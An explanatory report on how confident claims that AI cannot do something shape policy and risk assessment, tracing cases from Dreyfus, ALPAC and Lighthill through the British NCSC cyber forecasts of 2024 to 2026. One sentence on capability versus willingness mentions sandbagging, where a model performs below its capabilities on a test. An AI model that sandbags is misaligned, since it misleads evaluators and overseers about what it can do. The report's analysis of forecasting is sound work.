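# The Costs of Confident Claims About What AI Cannot Do, in Policy and Risk Assessment

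## What counts as a confident claim that AI cannot do something?

A capability denial is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot do a given task, or will not be able to do it by a given date. Scientists make such statements in papers, companies make them when arguing that a new model is safe to release, and intelligence analysts make them in threat assessments, which are official judgements of what hostile actors can do now or may do within a stated period. These statements can affect decisions. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. AI systems have since done some of the things that people confidently said they could not do, but other denials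 have held up, and some promises about what AI would do have failed.

On 7 May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber threats, published a forecast of how attackers would use AI. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", which on the scale that British analysts use means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%. The next sentence flatly denied that attackers could do without skilled people: "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." But if there is about a three-in-ten chance that fully automated attacks arrive, there is about the same chance that skilled people will not need to remain in the loop. Perhaps the analysts meant the sentence only to describe the likelier outcome, but an official who quoted it alone would have no way of knowing that.

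### The five parts of a denial

People can later check a claim that AI cannot do something only if it includes the task, the system, the conditions, the date and the level of confidence. The claim no longer holds once a system does the stated task under the stated conditions, within the stated period if there is one. If any of these details is missing, people can argue indefinitely about whether the claim still holds.

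Claims that AI cannot do something are seldom as detailed as one claim of success from July 2025. Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reprints the announcement, which says the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools and no internet. Another web post, *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, records that the model solved five of the six problems for 35 of 42 points, and that three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

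If a claim doesn't specify the task, nobody can say what would count as doing it. The NCSC glossary of May 2025 defines "AI design" and "vulnerability" but not "advanced" or "fully automated". Suppose a criminal picks a company and gives its name to an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision), which does the rest without further help. Analysts could disagree about whether that is fully automated without contradicting the text.

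Failing to name the system can do more damage, because "AI" covers programs of very different ability. Bowman (2021) reports in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that BERT, a language model from 2018, scored slightly below chance on a test of commonsense reasoning, while DeBERTa, from 2020, scored 96%. The claim that language models fail this test, though true of BERT, was badly wrong about DeBERTa. Even naming the model may not be enough, because a claim that the model cannot do something may not hold for a system that uses it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combine models with web access and other software.

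The conditions include the tools, the time and the number of tries, which is easy to overlook. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 5%, a single try fails 95% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in fifty tries is 92%. The true figure is often lower because real tries are seldom fully independent. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge, for example, will lack it on every try. Researchers call the effort put into getting a model's best performance elicitation, which can involve prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. One try with a plain prompt is very little elicitation, and anyone who claims on that basis that AI cannot do something should say how little was tried.

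Without a date, "AI cannot do this" could mean now, this decade or ever. Bengio and colleagues draw on evidence published before December 2025, which gives readers a fixed reference date. The NCSC's forecast runs "to 2027", which could mean the first day of that year or the last, so it covers either about twenty months or about thirty-two.

As for confidence, readers who find none stated will supply their own, and many will take a plain "cannot" or "will not" as certainty.

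### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts have a fixed vocabulary for stating how likely something is, called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) probability yardstick. PHIA is the office that leads on professional standards for analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the yardstick's seven terms and the approximate probability range for each.

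| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The ranges leave gaps (no term covers 22%), but this matters little because nobody could judge these probabilities that finely.

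The PHIA yardstick starts above zero and stops short of 100%, so it has no term for a flat denial. An analyst who is nearly sure that something will not happen can write "remote chance", which still allows for a chance of up to one in twenty. In its common analytical standards, PHIA asks analysts to use the yardstick for probabilistic language and to explain any other wording. The NCSC assessment's phrase "will need to remain in the loop" uses no yardstick term and comes with no explanation. It also leaves no room for a technical surprise, although the same assessment includes the warning "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of 55 to 75%.

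A single counterexample disproves a flat denial, but testing graded judgements takes a long run of them. If analysts use "unlikely" well, the events they call unlikely should happen 25 to 35 percent of the time, so one such event does not prove them wrong.

The UK government rates analytical confidence separately from likelihood. The confidence rating is high, moderate or low, and it reflects how good the information is, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst can call an event unlikely and have low confidence in that estimate. Low will often be the right rating for forecasts about AI, because the subject changes so fast. The published NCSC assessment of May 2025 does not include confidence ratings.

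### Four kinds of denial, and what would overturn them

The narrowest kind of confident claim is a report that a named model failed a test. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. The models mostly failed, although the best of them had scored about as well as top human competitors on contests that check only a final number. Later successes can't overturn a report like this, because it concerns what certain models did on one occasion, but a fault in the test could. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a failure on a single test item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because unclear wording, unstable output or a mistake in reading the answer might each explain it.

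Readers may conclude from such a report that language models cannot write Olympiad proofs, a broader claim that later success can overturn. In May 2025, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from the same contest, according to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's gold-medal result came two months later. Epoch AI also cautions against basing a new denial on the hardest problem at the July Olympiad, because failure on a "brutal" problem rules out only extremely rapid progress.

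A dated forecast is a bigger commitment. In 2021 Wei's doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, asked Wei to predict how well AI would do at mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic, as Wei recalled in the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. This was strictly a forecast of a score, but it implied that systems would not do much better by then. In July 2025, Wei reported a gold-medal result on far harder problems. A flat forecast that AI will not do something by a certain date is wrong if there is one documented success before then under the stated conditions. If there is none, the forecast was right, and anyone counting wrong forecasts has to count the right ones too.

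Some claims rule out a whole method permanently. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman quotes the claim and accepts it under some definitions of meaning. If meaning is the link between language and a reality outside it, a system trained only on text has no access to that link. The claim is then about whether a system truly understands, and Bowman points out that it implies nothing about how well the system will do tasks that take place entirely in language. Only a flaw in the argument or a different definition of meaning could overturn it, so test scores are irrelevant. If someone restated it as a prediction, such as that no model trained on text will ever translate legal contracts accurately, a single model that did so would disprove it.

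The remaining kind of claim is about what people can do with AI. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that in the near term only highly capable state actors would be able to harness AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, implying that nobody else would. In December 2026 KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. That is strong evidence about the models, but a laboratory result cannot show whether any criminal group has done something similar to a real company. Incident investigators would have to establish that. One well-documented case would disprove the NCSC's claim, but a lack of known cases supports it only weakly, because attackers hide and victims often keep quiet.

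### Underclaiming and overclaiming

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, introduced the term "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make current systems seem much less capable than they are. Overclaiming is stating that systems can do more than the evidence shows. Bowman gives the example of a prominent 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation. The argument against underclaiming does not justify hype, which Bowman thinks is probably worst in industry publicity and the media.

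Underclaiming is an error in describing current AI systems. A forecaster can describe them accurately and still be wrong about next year's systems, but forecasting errors need different remedies. Bowman suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reports of failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. This rule covers two of the five parts of a claim, the system and the conditions.

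### Capability, reliability, willingness and harm

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Requiring reliable success excludes lucky guesses.

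Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad the failures are. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

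One of the consistency measures that Rabanser and colleagues use shows how much reliability can differ from capability. They run a task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

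How reliably an AI system must succeed depends on its use. A bank that wants an agent to handle payments needs it to succeed nearly every time. If each payment independently has a 90% chance of going through correctly, ten in a row will all do so only 35% of the time. An attacker who can easily retry may need just one success. The same system can therefore be capable of a task but not reliable enough for a particular use, and a careless writer will report that unreliability as "AI cannot".

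Willingness is also separate from capability. A model's refusal to write malware is not evidence that it cannot. A model may also perform below its capabilities on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows for this difference. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET, it requires developers to consider a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do).

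Real-world harm requires more than a capable system. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials assess malicious risks by balancing attackers' intent against their capability. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that British officials warned in November 2026 that AI was helping to uncover software flaws at great scale, but that experts had not observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. It would have been wrong to infer from the absence of such a rise that AI could not find the flaws.

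### From test result to decision

A denial usually reaches government in stages. Researchers test particular models and publish a paper, often well after better models have appeared. In one sample of papers, Bowman found a median lag of nearly three years. A review or news story then condenses the paper, and officials read the condensed version alongside other material. The NCSC, for example, combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources into judgements meant to inform policy. Other departments turn such judgements into scores. The Cabinet Office, for example, uses the yardstick to rate the likelihood of malicious attacks over the next two years. Each writer has good reason to shorten, and the conditions are the easiest thing to cut. "These six models, without tools, in March" can become "current models" in a summary and "AI" in an official report, so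 the minister who sets a budget may read only that AI cannot do the task.

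## Which official reports and laws rested on what AI could not do?

Since the 1960s, governments have paid for assessments of what computers cannot do, and at least twice, funding for a line of research largely ended soon after a negative assessment. The timing doesn't prove that the assessment was the reason. Officials usually have other reasons too, such as cost, need or foreign competition, and a claim that AI cannot do something matters most when they would have decided differently without it. Some well-known official statements about AI, such as a prediction that it will cause no catastrophe in the next three years, are claims about risk, not capability.

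### A philosopher at RAND, 1965

The first case, Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), was barely official. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus, a philosopher, to evaluate its new AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He got the job through his brother, a computer specialist at RAND. Dreyfus compared the field's promises with its results and concluded that digital computers were close to the limit of what they could do. RAND printed the paper as a courtesy, with a note that the views were his own.

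Much of Dreyfus's evidence came from chess. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a digital computer would be world champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Dreyfus wrote that with two years left, no program could play "even amateur chess". A program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Theorem proving had also fallen short of predictions. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but no machine had done so by then.

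Dreyfus then tried to explain the failures. He argued that a digital computer can handle only separate, unambiguous pieces of information, whereas people get by without making everything explicit. They keep countless possibilities at the edge of awareness, pick out what is essential, and leave words and situations vague until they need to be precise. For example, someone betting on a horse race will usually look at the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But occasionally something else decides the race, such as a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, and nobody could list all such facts in advance. A machine would never finish checking them all, and if it checked only a fixed list, it would sometimes miss the fact that mattered. Chess raised a similar difficulty. Whether a piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including which other pieces are in danger, so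 a complete definition of "danger" is circular.

From this argument Dreyfus concluded that computers could manage rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as logic problems and draughts. He expected them to make only limited progress in chess, Go and the harder parts of mathematics. He thought they could not handle everyday language, riddles or the recognition of varied or distorted patterns, and that progress there would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

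Dreyfus's critique described the programs of 1965 better than many of their promoters did. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, calls it the most substantive critique of the early years and guesses that it would have been persuasive at the time. Newell and Simon attacked it, as did Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties.

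Dreyfus's forecast was much weaker than his description. Partway through the paper, he wrote that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near", and that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines and better programming would bring. Twenty pages later, after a philosophical argument but no new experiments, he wrote that "the boundary is near".

Simon's prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Today's language models translate, answer riddles and hold conversations. All of these systems run on digital computers, so Dreyfus's denial, as he stated it, no longer holds. A defender could reply that modern neural networks don't follow explicit rules and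 are closer to the different sort of machine that Dreyfus had in mind. This reply has some merit, but Dreyfus had accepted that a digital computer could simulate such a machine in principle, and had ruled it out in practice.

The paper recommended that researchers work on cooperation between people and computers. It didn't call for any specific funding cut, and it conceded that people who wanted to continue with AI "cannot be refuted".

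### Machine translation, 1966

The next denial came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which the National Academy of Sciences set up in 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation had been funding research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade. They had asked for the committee to advise them on this spending.

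ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) stated what it was denying more carefully than most. It defined machine translation as going by algorithm from machine-readable text to useful text in another language, without human translation or editing. It said there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The committee added that no one could guarantee against a sudden success, but thought one "very unlikely". The claim specifies the task, the conditions and a level of confidence, but its timeframe is vague.

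The committee had three kinds of evidence. First, after eight years of work, a Georgetown University project had tried to produce useful translations in 1962 and needed people to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Second, a reading test compared machine output with human translations of the same Russian documents. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and understood 29% less. Human editing narrowed the gap but did not close it. Third, the committee printed samples from four systems that had each translated the same article on space biology, including one that translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets".

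John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, criticizes the committee's handling of those samples in *ALPAC* (1996). The committee set them beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones read better. But the 1954 system had translated only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article that nobody had prepared their dictionaries for. Two of the four later systems were also experimental prototypes, which the committee didn't mention. The word "useful" is also a problem, because the reading test compared machine output with human translation, and a scientist who can't read Russian and has no translator might have found even the raw output useful.

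The denial was only part of ALPAC's case. The committee spent the first half of its report on whether the government needed machine translation at all. It found about 500 translators looking for work through the Washington employment office, and no requests there for a full-time translator. The Air Force's machine-aided service cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 for human translators on contract, and took 109 days on average to deliver a document. The committee said its attitude might have been different "if there were some pressing need". There would have been no case for cutting funding if machines had already translated well and cheaply. But if the agencies had badly needed translators, the same poor results might have led the committee to ask for more research.

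The members still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science and to fund practical improvements to translation, including machine aids for human translators. Before publication, officials worried that people who read the report on its own might stop funding computational linguistics as well. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for that field, and the Academy printed it at the front of the report.

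According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and conveyed to the public and other scientists that it was hopeless. But some of the decline had come earlier. Projects at the Universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received nothing since 1963. Others continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science* after the committee had published, still counted the CIA among the few institutions with a project. So although a standard AI textbook quoted by Muehlhauser states that the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, that can't have happened at once. The total was probably smaller than people remember. The committee's figure of $20 million over ten years included computer equipment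 and other items, and Hutchins puts spending on American translation research nearer $12 million or $13 million.

The committee's 1966 denial that useful machine translation was in immediate prospect held up. SYSTRAN, a descendant of one of the four systems, went into service with the US Air Force in 1970 and with the European Commission a few years later, but people mostly used its output to skim documents or as a draft to correct. Free translation on the web came in the late 1990s, and neural networks made raw output good enough for many everyday purposes from about 2016. Thirty years after the report, Hutchins still thought that the committee had been "quite right to be sceptical" about quality, and right to recommend machine aids. But he faulted it for considering only what American scientists and agencies needed translated from Russian and overlooking the needs of international business,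 while researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress.

### British research funding, 1973

A few years later, a British review used the committee's finding as evidence. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh University, which had one of the two main groups, was pressing for an American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked a mathematician from outside AI to survey the field. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the survey was meant to help the council decide which requests to support.

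In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), James Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which was supposed to connect the other two, covered robots and general problem-solving programs. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C. He found widespread discouragement in B and doubted that it held the field together.

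The main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows far faster than the number of pieces. Twenty facts can be grouped into about a million subsets and fifty facts into about a thousand trillion, so a program that searches through combinations soon runs out of time, however fast the computer. Lighthill observed that programs succeeded when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem. This was a good account of the programs of 1972, but it applied less well to later systems that learned from large amounts of data and so avoided most of the search.

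Several of the particular claims can be checked against later events.

| Lighthill's claim in 1972 | Period stated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" | None | Overtaken: during the 1990s banks and postal services began using machines that read handwritten cheques and addresses |
| Machines can learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits | None | Overtaken: shops were selling dictation software for continuous speech by 1997 |
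| Learning programs "are not considered applicable to computer chess" | "At present" | True at the time; DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017 |
| It is unrealistic to expect highly general systems that learn and can handle a large store of knowledge | The 20th century | Held up |

The claim with a definite end date did best, though four claims are far too few to show a pattern. On machine translation, Lighthill relied on the American committee and wrote that nothing since 1966 had weakened its conclusion. On chess, his survey already disagreed with Dreyfus. It reported that the best programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs, so Dreyfus's statement, which was accurate in 1965, had become false within seven years.

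The optimists' predictions were less accurate. Scientists whom Lighthill describes as able and respected had written to say that an all-purpose intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s. In a survey from the same period, reproduced by Muehlhauser, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines with the intelligence of an adult human within twenty years, which meant by the early 1990s.

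Accounts of what followed differ considerably. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities. An introduction to an online copy of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, lasting almost a decade. But the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years for the field, despite the trouble the report caused for basic research. These accounts can all be roughly right, since Nilsson was writing about the whole field, not only Britain.

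Historical research casts doubt on the idea that the report was an independent finding that changed the council's mind. Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's private papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" and links it to the council's worries about cost. Agar also argues that Lighthill criticised category B because he believed throughout his long career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Someone with that belief could have opposed general robotics research even if the robots had worked somewhat better.

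In a reply that the council published alongside the survey, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued that category B was basic research with its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. A report on what robots could do in 1972 could not show whether that knowledge was worth public money. Lighthill's claims about what AI could not do probably strengthened a case that the council was already inclined to accept. He never regretted the outcome, and in a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he maintained that the changes after the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish".

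### The White House, 2016

In October 2016, with machine learning advancing fast, the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report dealt mostly with the AI of the day, but it also took a position on general AI, meaning a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The passage is reproduced in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about such systems. The report described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and said that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had "made little headway". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away.

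The 2016 report based its forecast that general AI was at least decades away on expert opinion and offered no test or trend to support it. A footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away. Since 2030 was only fourteen years off, at least some experts disagreed with the consensus described in the main text. The same footnote cited Simon's chess prediction and the early hopes for machine translation as warnings against optimism. Those failed predictions from the 1950s are evidence that AI researchers have been too optimistic before, but they don't show how far away general AI was in 2016.

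Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quotes the officials' conclusion that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". This conclusion probably rested partly on the forecast, but the officials also thought that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, because work on present-day safety and security was the best preparation for later dangers. If they were right, they didn't need the forecast. They also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges these might bring. MIRI, an organisation focused on the risks of superintelligence, called the result "very promising", which suggests that the officials had not dismissed those risks outright.

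If "at least decades" means at least twenty years, the forecast runs to 2036 and is still open. Today's systems can't yet match people at every kind of cognitive work. But the reasoning about the chasm looks much weaker than it did. A single model can now write software, translate between dozens of languages and solve olympiad problems, and researchers got there largely by training the same kind of system on more data with more computing power. The second reason also looks weaker, because the government may want measures against a near danger that make little sense against a remote one, such as testing a model for biological weapons knowledge before a company releases it.

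### The European Commission's draft AI Act, 2021

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, about a year after OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each task. The draft contained no rules for general-purpose models of this kind. The Commission did not claim that such models would remain unimportant, although in hindsight the omission looks as if it rested on that assumption. It described its definition of AI as "technology neutral and future proof", and said it wanted such a definition because the technology was changing fast.

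The omission arose because the Commission's draft attached duties to an AI system's intended purpose. A company selling software to rank job applicants or mark exams would face strict requirements, whatever techniques the software used. But a model that could serve many purposes had no specific intended purpose to trigger those requirements. In November 2021, Slovenia, which was then chairing the negotiations between member states, proposed stating explicitly that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. The negotiators had to decide whether the duties should fall on the maker of the model or the company that built a product on it.

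The Commission did not attribute the gap to any judgement about what AI could do. Its draft assumed that developers can say in advance what their systems are for. That was true of most AI products on sale in 2021, but not of ChatGPT, which became the best-known AI product after OpenAI released it in November 2022. The European Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024, and those rules began to apply in August 2025. The final law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a rough proxy for what the model can do. Legislators can leave a gap without underrating the technology, and an accurate forecast of GPT-3's successors would not have closed this one unless somebody had also redesigned the rules.

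### The House of Lords committee, 2024

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. Its members expected the technology to bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. They thought a catastrophe that killed thousands of people in the UK and did tens of billions of pounds of damage was "not likely" within three years, though they couldn't rule it out. They thought it "almost certain" that no existential risks would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade.

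On the PHIA yardstick, "highly likely" leaves a chance of about 10 to 20% that an existential risk materialises within ten years. That would be alarming for any other danger, though most readers will have found the wording reassuring. The members may have been using the phrase in its everyday sense, in which case nobody can tell what chance they had in mind. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention ought to care a great deal whether the chance is 1% or 15%.

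The odds supported the committee's recommendation that ministers pay more attention to nearer risks, such as cyber attacks and disinformation, and to the economic opportunities. The committee thought ministers had become too preoccupied with extreme risks. It was equally worried that Britain would fall behind and come to depend on foreign technology companies, and this concern would have supported the same recommendation even if the odds had been somewhat higher. Lords committees can only advise, and ministers kept the institute they had set up in November 2023 to test advanced models, renaming it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

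The three-year forecast runs until February 2027 and the ten-year forecast until 2034. The first period will probably pass without incident, but that would be little evidence of how well the committee judged the odds, and no evidence of what the models could do. The members were uneasy that nobody had warning indicators for a rapid rise in capabilities, and called this a blind spot.

### The US administration, 2025 and 2026

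In August 2025, American officials made claims about AI's capability, or at least about how fast it was growing. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found less of an advance than they had expected. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was referring to predictions that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the best models were clustering around similar scores. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, went further and called the idea of imminent general AI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

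Clustering among companies is evidence against the prediction that a single company would pull far ahead. It doesn't show how fast the whole group is advancing, because companies can stay close together whether progress is fast or slow. One release that fell short of expectations is also weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The hacking results that KBY Technologies reported in December 2026 show that progress had not stopped, at least on that kind of task.

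The administration made its most important early decisions before these claims appeared, so the claims can't have caused them. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, and the White House published an AI plan in July that aimed to remove regulatory obstacles. Both were meant to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors. The August statements gave officials a further reason to keep the policy they had already chosen.

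Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 concerned risk. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that the president had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Someone could believe that and still expect machines to surpass people at every task. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. An administration that thought AI had stopped advancing would have had little reason to choose that name.

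By early November the tone had softened. Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Meanwhile, members of Congress were proposing bills to regulate the most advanced models. Trump's objection to strict rules was about competition, so it would stand even if everyone agreed on what the models could do. New evidence of AI's abilities might not weaken it, because an official who sees a race with China may take that evidence as a reason to go faster.

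## How did British cyber threat assessments judge what AI attackers could not do?

The NCSC attaches probabilities to its statements about AI, which few governments do. It published assessments of how attackers would use AI in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, and at least the first two are old enough to compare with events. The NCSC mostly foresaw the methods attackers would use. It was less accurate about which parts of an attack AI could not do, and it gave no probability for several of those statements. It forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027", which leaves either a few weeks or about thirteen months, depending on whether the phrase means the start or the end of that year. There seems to be no public record of a hostile actor carrying out such an attack.

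The first assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead from January 2024. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the second, described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. The third, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers current trends and projections to 2028. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, makes several forecasts for the same period.

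### The judgements in percentages

The main judgements and their terms on the probability yardstick are as follows. "None" means the NCSC used no yardstick term, and the forecasts dated November 2026 are from the annual review.

| Published | Judgement | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Attackers will make "more advanced" uses of AI before 2025 | 25 to 35% | No clear public case from that period |
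| January 2024 | Only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources will make more sophisticated uses of AI | 80 to 90% | Mostly held on expertise, wrong on training data |
| January 2024 | Writing malware, finding flaws and moving through networks will still rely on human expertise in the near term | None | Overtaken in tests, but the claim had no end date |
| January 2024 | For two years, AI will give the most capable states only minimal help in moving through networks | None | Probably overtaken in September 2025 |
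| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | 25 to 35% | Still running |
| May 2025 | Skilled attackers will need to remain in the loop | None | Overtaken in a test; no public case by a hostile actor |
| May 2025 | In the near term, only highly capable states will harness AI's full potential in advanced operations | None | Too vague to judge |
| May 2025 | AI will add to attacks by improving existing methods, not by creating new ones | 80 to 90% | Held so far |
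| May 2025 | Most other groups will use or adapt commercial and open-source models | 95 to just under 100% | Held so far |
| May 2025 | There will be a technical surprise | 55 to 75% | Arguably happened, but the NCSC did not define it |
| November 2026 | By 2028, attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | 80 to 90% | Still running |
| November 2026 | By 2028, China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations | 80 to 90% | Still running |
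| November 2026 | AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors | 25 to 35% | Still running |

In both of the first two assessments, the NCSC said it uses the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction", but it did not use it for the statements in the four rows marked "None". Some sentences can do without a probability term, since a document with "almost certainly" in every line would be tiring to read. But these four were forecasts of what AI would not do, and readers most need to know how sure the analysts were about forecasts of that kind.

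All six key judgements at the front of the May 2025 assessment use a yardstick term, and none mentions a limit on automation. The unhedged sentences about skilled attackers and highly capable states come later, in the detailed text. Someone who read only the first page would have seen a warning that AI would make attacks more frequent and more intense, but not the claims about what AI could not do. A security team would have found those claims if it read on to learn what it could safely ignore.

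### The forecast of January 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deceiving people, for example by writing fraudulent emails without the usual spelling mistakes. It expected much less help with technical work. It rated the uplift that three groups of attackers would get at each stage of an attack, on a scale from minimal to significant. It expected novices to get significant uplift in phishing but none in lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Even the most capable states were expected to get only minimal uplift in lateral movement. The NCSC didn't define the points on the scale, so readers can't tell how much better an attacker with "moderate" uplift should be.

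The NCSC's analysts thought the main obstacle was data. They wrote that AI could produce malware able to evade security filters "only if it is trained on quality exploit data", and gave a 40 to 50% chance that highly capable states had enough malware to train a model for this. Attackers turned out to be able to do a lot without training a model, because AI companies were selling general-purpose models that already wrote and tested software. The NCSC had partly allowed for this, as it saw a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

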